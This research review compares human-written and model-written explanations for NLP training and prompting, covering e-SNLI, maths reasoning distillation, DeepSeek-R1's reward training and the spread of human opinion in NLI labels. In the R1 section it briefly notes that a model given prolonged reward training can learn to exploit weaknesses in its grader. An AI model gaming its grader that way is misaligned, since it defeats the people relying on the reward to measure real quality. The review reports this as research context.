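Some of the 29-point human lead on e-SNLI must come from unequal conditions. Dhaini and colleagues told the models not to reveal or hint at the label, but the e-SNLI workers had no such rule, and nearly all their explanations give the label away. For the small classifiers on HealthFC, the models led people by at most about four points, less than the variation between classifiers.

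The August 2026 study *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* avoids this kind of leakage by attaching explanations only to the solved examples in a prompt, never to the question the model has to answer. Four models, from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.3-70B, received six examples at a time, drawn from questions they had got wrong without help. The explanations came from people, the model under test, GPT-4o mini or o3-mini. Only ECQA and e-SNLI had human-written explanations. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

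| Task | Examples without explanations | Human | Model's own | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | – | 55.6 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1 | – | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Judging causes in stories | 61.9 | – | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| School maths | 72.4 | – | 69.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 |

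The researchers correctly conclude that model explanations are broadly competitive with human ones, but on the two tasks where they could compare them, neither kind raised accuracy by even one point over examples without explanations. Model explanations raised accuracy by more than 20 points on sarcasm and logic, but nobody had collected human explanations for those tasks, so we don't know whether they would have worked as well. The choice of model also matters. On e-SNLI, accuracy was 9 points lower with explanations from o3-mini than with those from GPT-4o mini.

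To test whether the content of the explanations mattered, the researchers paired each example with another example's explanation. The next table shows the change in percentage points compared with correctly matched explanations. In the last column, model-written explanations came from another dataset.

| Task | Human, swapped | Model's own, swapped | GPT-4o mini, swapped | o3-mini, swapped | From another dataset |
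|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | +0.2 | −6.2 | −12.4 | −0.2 | −8.1 |
| e-SNLI | −10.6 | −5.3 | −16.2 | −12.8 | −11.3 |
| Spotting sarcasm | – | +6.3 | −3.3 | −6.1 | −10.1 |
| True-or-false logic | – | −9.8 | −18.1 | −7.0 | −9.0 |
| Judging causes in stories | – | −5.4 | −8.6 | −7.4 | −2.9 |
| School maths | – | −2.2 | −2.3 | −4.8 | −3.5 |

Mismatched explanations clearly hurt performance on e-SNLI, whether humans or models wrote them. On ECQA, mismatching the human explanations made no difference, so the models apparently got little from the content of those explanations. The researchers used a measure of faithfulness to select the examples in the matched prompts, so this selection may account for part of each difference.

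### When the explanation is a worked solution

In mathematics, the explanation label is usually a full solution, and the evidence against having humans write it is strongest. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions to 50 competition-style problems from volunteers who had all competed in mathematics and from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. Such a model writes a long solution with false starts and checks before it answers.

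The volunteers produced four versions. In the first, they wrote out their thinking in much more detail than a textbook would. In the second, they divided the solutions into labelled phases, including one for noticing mistakes, and in the third they added simple special cases. In the fourth, they put the steps in the order someone might discover them. Du and colleagues had noticed that people tend to write up a solution after finding it, so that conclusions appear before the steps that led to them.

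They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, on each set and tested it on 256 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

| Source of training solutions | Number | Accuracy per attempt | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 20 | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| Reasoning model | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| People, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| People, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
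| People, fourth version, after a model edited it | 50 | 7.8–10.0% | 15.6–18.0% |
| Ordinary language model | 4,953 | 11.5% | 14.5% |

A larger maths model without this training scored 11.7% per attempt. The human solutions were about as long as the reasoning model's, so length doesn't explain the gap. Training on nearly 5,000 solutions from an ordinary model helped far less than training on 20 from the reasoning model, so it isn't enough for a machine to write the solutions.

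Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' styles varied too much for a model to learn from 50 examples. QwQ and the model they trained belong to the same family, which may also have made QwQ's solutions easier to imitate, but they didn't test a different family. Smaller versions of the model, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, did no better after training on QwQ's solutions than the larger maths model had done without them.

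Most surprisingly, fifty of the reasoning model's solutions with wrong final answers worked as well as fifty with correct ones (21.2% against 19.3% per attempt). Removing phrases such as "but wait" also made little difference. The model seems to have learned a way of working, and very little mathematics, from these solutions.

### A thousand machine explanations against ten thousand human ones

In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) reached a similar conclusion about what they call patterned tasks, which people solve with the same steps every time. One of their tasks is to decide whether two numbers in a company's report refer to the same fact. For example, a table and a paragraph in one annual report both give 1,257,674 treasury shares. The procedure is to find each number, work out what it measures, match the names and dates, and compare.

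Eight professional annotators explained 10,000 examples, and two financial experts checked them. The alternative method, PARO, gives a large language model the procedure and two human-written explanations, then has it explain new examples without seeing the answers. Pang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, first on the explanations and then on 100,000 questions with a reward for each correct answer.

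| Explanations in the first stage | Matching numbers (F1) | Classifying bank transactions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human | 82.3 | 87.2 |
| 10,000 human | 83.2 | – |
| 1,000 from PARO | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| 1,000 from the large model's unguided reasoning | 79.4 | 85.6 |

Pang and colleagues report that PARO matches human datasets ten times larger. This is true of the one task with 10,000 human explanations, but there the extra 9,000 added less than one point. The ten-to-one ratio therefore mostly reflects how little the second stage of training depends on the first. Before the second stage, the larger human set had a ten-point advantage (59.4 against 49.1), and training on the 100,000 questions nearly erased it.

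The quality of the explanations mattered just as little. When the researchers used GPT-4.1 to make a quarter of the 1,000 human explanations wrong, the final F1 score was 82.6, slightly higher than with the originals.

PARO still relies on people, who set out the procedure, wrote the two examples and supplied the answers for the second stage. The annotators' thousands of explanations may have been repetitive because the task itself is repetitive. Pang and colleagues don't claim that the method suits problems where each case needs a different approach. NLI probably falls between repetitive tasks and problems of that kind, since comparing two sentences is a routine, but the swing pair and the race-track pair require different knowledge.

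### Learning without any explanations

A reward for correct answers can even do without the first stage. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero this way. For each problem it wrote 16 solutions, and a program checked the final answers and the format. The training then compared each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

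Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely, without anyone supplying or grading the steps.

R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues argue that human solutions can limit a model, because people often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. This fits what Du and colleagues saw in their volunteers' work. However, R1-Zero still started with some human reasoning, because its base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code written by people.

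The solutions were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the released model, R1, the researchers added a few thousand examples in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. For tasks such as writing, where no program can reliably check the result, they used human annotation. They limited reward-based training on these tasks to a few hundred steps because, with more, a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in its grader.

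Explanations like those in e-SNLI are similar to writing in that a program can't easily check their quality. It can check that a model labelled the swing pair neutral, but it can't easily check that "child does not imply daughter" is a good reason. Rewarding correct labels may therefore improve the labels without checking the reasons.

### Filtering by the right answer

Many researchers rely on that same check when they build training sets. They have a model explain and label each example, then discard the explanations that come with a wrong label. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, examined what gets through when the task is to label claims on social media as real or fake. They removed one step of an explanation at a time and measured:

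contribution of a step = log p(label | claim, full explanation) − log p(label | claim, explanation without the step)

If removing a step raises the label's probability from 0.80 to 0.85, the step's contribution is ln(0.80) − ln(0.85), or about −0.06, which means the step made the label less probable. In explanations that ended in the right label, about 43% of the steps had a negative contribution, and most of the rest contributed almost nothing. With only two possible labels, a bad explanation has a good chance of ending in the right one.

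Stronger reasoning models made the problem worse because they checked more details, and any detail that failed the check could lead them to call a claim fake. As a result, they called too many claims fake. Wang and colleagues therefore scored 948,000 explanations by the contributions of their steps and kept 200,000 for training.

A step with a low contribution isn't always useless, because two steps that each prove a claim false would both look redundant. Wang and colleagues' measure identifies explanations that are efficient for a particular model, but a reader might still want both pieces of evidence.

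Filtering explanations by faithfulness has helped less so far. In the August 2026 prompting study, choosing the model's own most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about one point on average. The researchers tried two measures of faithfulness, which gave opposite results for about half of the explanations.

### Can models recover the spread of human opinion?

Different people can choose different labels for a sentence pair and have good reasons for each, so a replacement for human explanations should also reproduce that variety. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, tested this on 341 NLI pairs that 100 people had labelled. A language model estimated what share of people would choose each label, and the researchers measured how far off it was:

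distance = ½ × (sum over the three labels of |people's share − model's share|)

If people split 60%, 30% and 10% and the model estimates 80%, 15% and 5%, the distance (lower is better) is ½ × (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20.

| What the model received besides the sentence pair | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.284 | 0.289 |
| A few people's labels and their explanations | 0.269 | 0.223 |
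| The same labels with model explanations | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| One model explanation for each label, no human labels | 0.310 | 0.275 |

When the models had the human labels, human and model explanations produced almost the same results. Without those labels, model explanations helped GPT-4o only slightly and made Llama 3's estimates worse by this measure. Most of the information about what people thought came from the human annotators. A third model, Mixtral, could not use either kind of explanation.

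*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) makes the reason clearer. Four language models explained labels for 500 pairs from VariErr, for which human annotators had explained an average of 1.76 labels per pair. The models could decline to explain a label that had no reasonable justification, but three of them explained all three labels for every pair, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87. Because models will defend almost any label, their explanations are not evidence that a label is plausible, whereas a person's explanation is some evidence.

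Zuo and colleagues then had each model score its own explanations from 0 to 1, and removed those with low scores. This generally brought the mix of labels closer to the choices of 100 people, especially for the larger models, until the cut-off reached about 0.8. Above that, the filter began to remove good explanations too. The models gave lower scores when competing explanations were shown together. Llama 8B's average score fell from 0.80 when it scored explanations one at a time to 0.50 when it scored all its explanations together. Removing the labels that models rejected also improved a training set more than removing those that human annotators had rejected.

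All of this evidence concerns written sentence pairs. Riedler and colleagues found that when a photograph replaced the premise, every model they tested was worse at matching the spread of people's labels.

### Variety of wording and variety of reasons

A model that matches the spread of human labels may not have found the same range of reasons. In *EVADE*, explanations from the two larger models shared fewer three-word sequences with each other than people's did, but were more alike in meaning (a similarity of 0.58–0.60, against 0.53 for people). The models were told not to repeat themselves, and they seem to have avoided repeating wording better than they avoided repeating ideas.

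*Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations written by 26 graduate students with GPT-4o's, on a task that allows many different answers. Each explanation had to connect a picture to an unexpected outcome. For a picture of a backpack on a bench and an outcome in which someone is arrested, one explanation was that someone had hidden drugs in the bag while the owner was away. On a five-point scale for specificity, the students' explanations averaged 2.29 and GPT-4o's averaged 3.46. When GPT-4o revised the students' explanations, their average rose to 3.63.

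GPT-4o also rated the explanations, including its own, and a human panel might have scored the students differently. Son and colleagues describe human explanations as more diverse, but their measure supports this for only one of the two subtasks. The students used more varied language to explain odd-looking pictures with ordinary outcomes. For ordinary pictures with odd outcomes, GPT-4o's language was more varied, perhaps partly because its explanations were almost three times as long. The measure also counts word sequences, so it can miss differences in ideas. Two people may use much the same words even if one blames planted drugs and the other blames a stolen bag.

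### What a model's reason is evidence of

The argument "child does not imply daughter" is equally good whether a crowdworker or a model wrote it. Authorship is therefore secondary when an explanation is used to teach a classifier or give a reader a justification, and researchers can judge the text itself. But in training, explanations with wrong conclusions sometimes worked as well as correct ones, so a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the explanations it learned from are fit for people to read or to use as reference answers.

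An annotator's explanation can also be evidence of how people read the sentences. For example, of 100 people who call the swing pair neutral, 40 might mention the family relationship and 10 might mention that the woman may not be playing. This evidence is imperfect because people can be wrong about their own reasons, and it is weaker still when researchers chose the label for them. But 100 explanations from a model would show only how often that model produces each argument, so they can't replace human explanations in a project that studies why people disagree, or whose reading of an insult differs from the majority's.

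Replacing many human writers with one model also changes the kind of mistakes that explanations contain. Crowdworkers misread sentences in different ways, but a model that misunderstands how a phrase is used may repeat the same error, in fluent prose, wherever the phrase appears. The model may not catch the error when asked to check its own work, and people who respond to grammar more than content may also miss it.

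Human review helps with such errors but doesn't reveal people's own reasons for their labels, because people readily accept reasons that others wrote, as they did in VariErr. A reviewer who approves a model's explanation finds the argument acceptable but may have had a different reason in mind. To record that reason, researchers would have to ask people for their own labels and explanations before showing them the model's, at least for a sample of the data.
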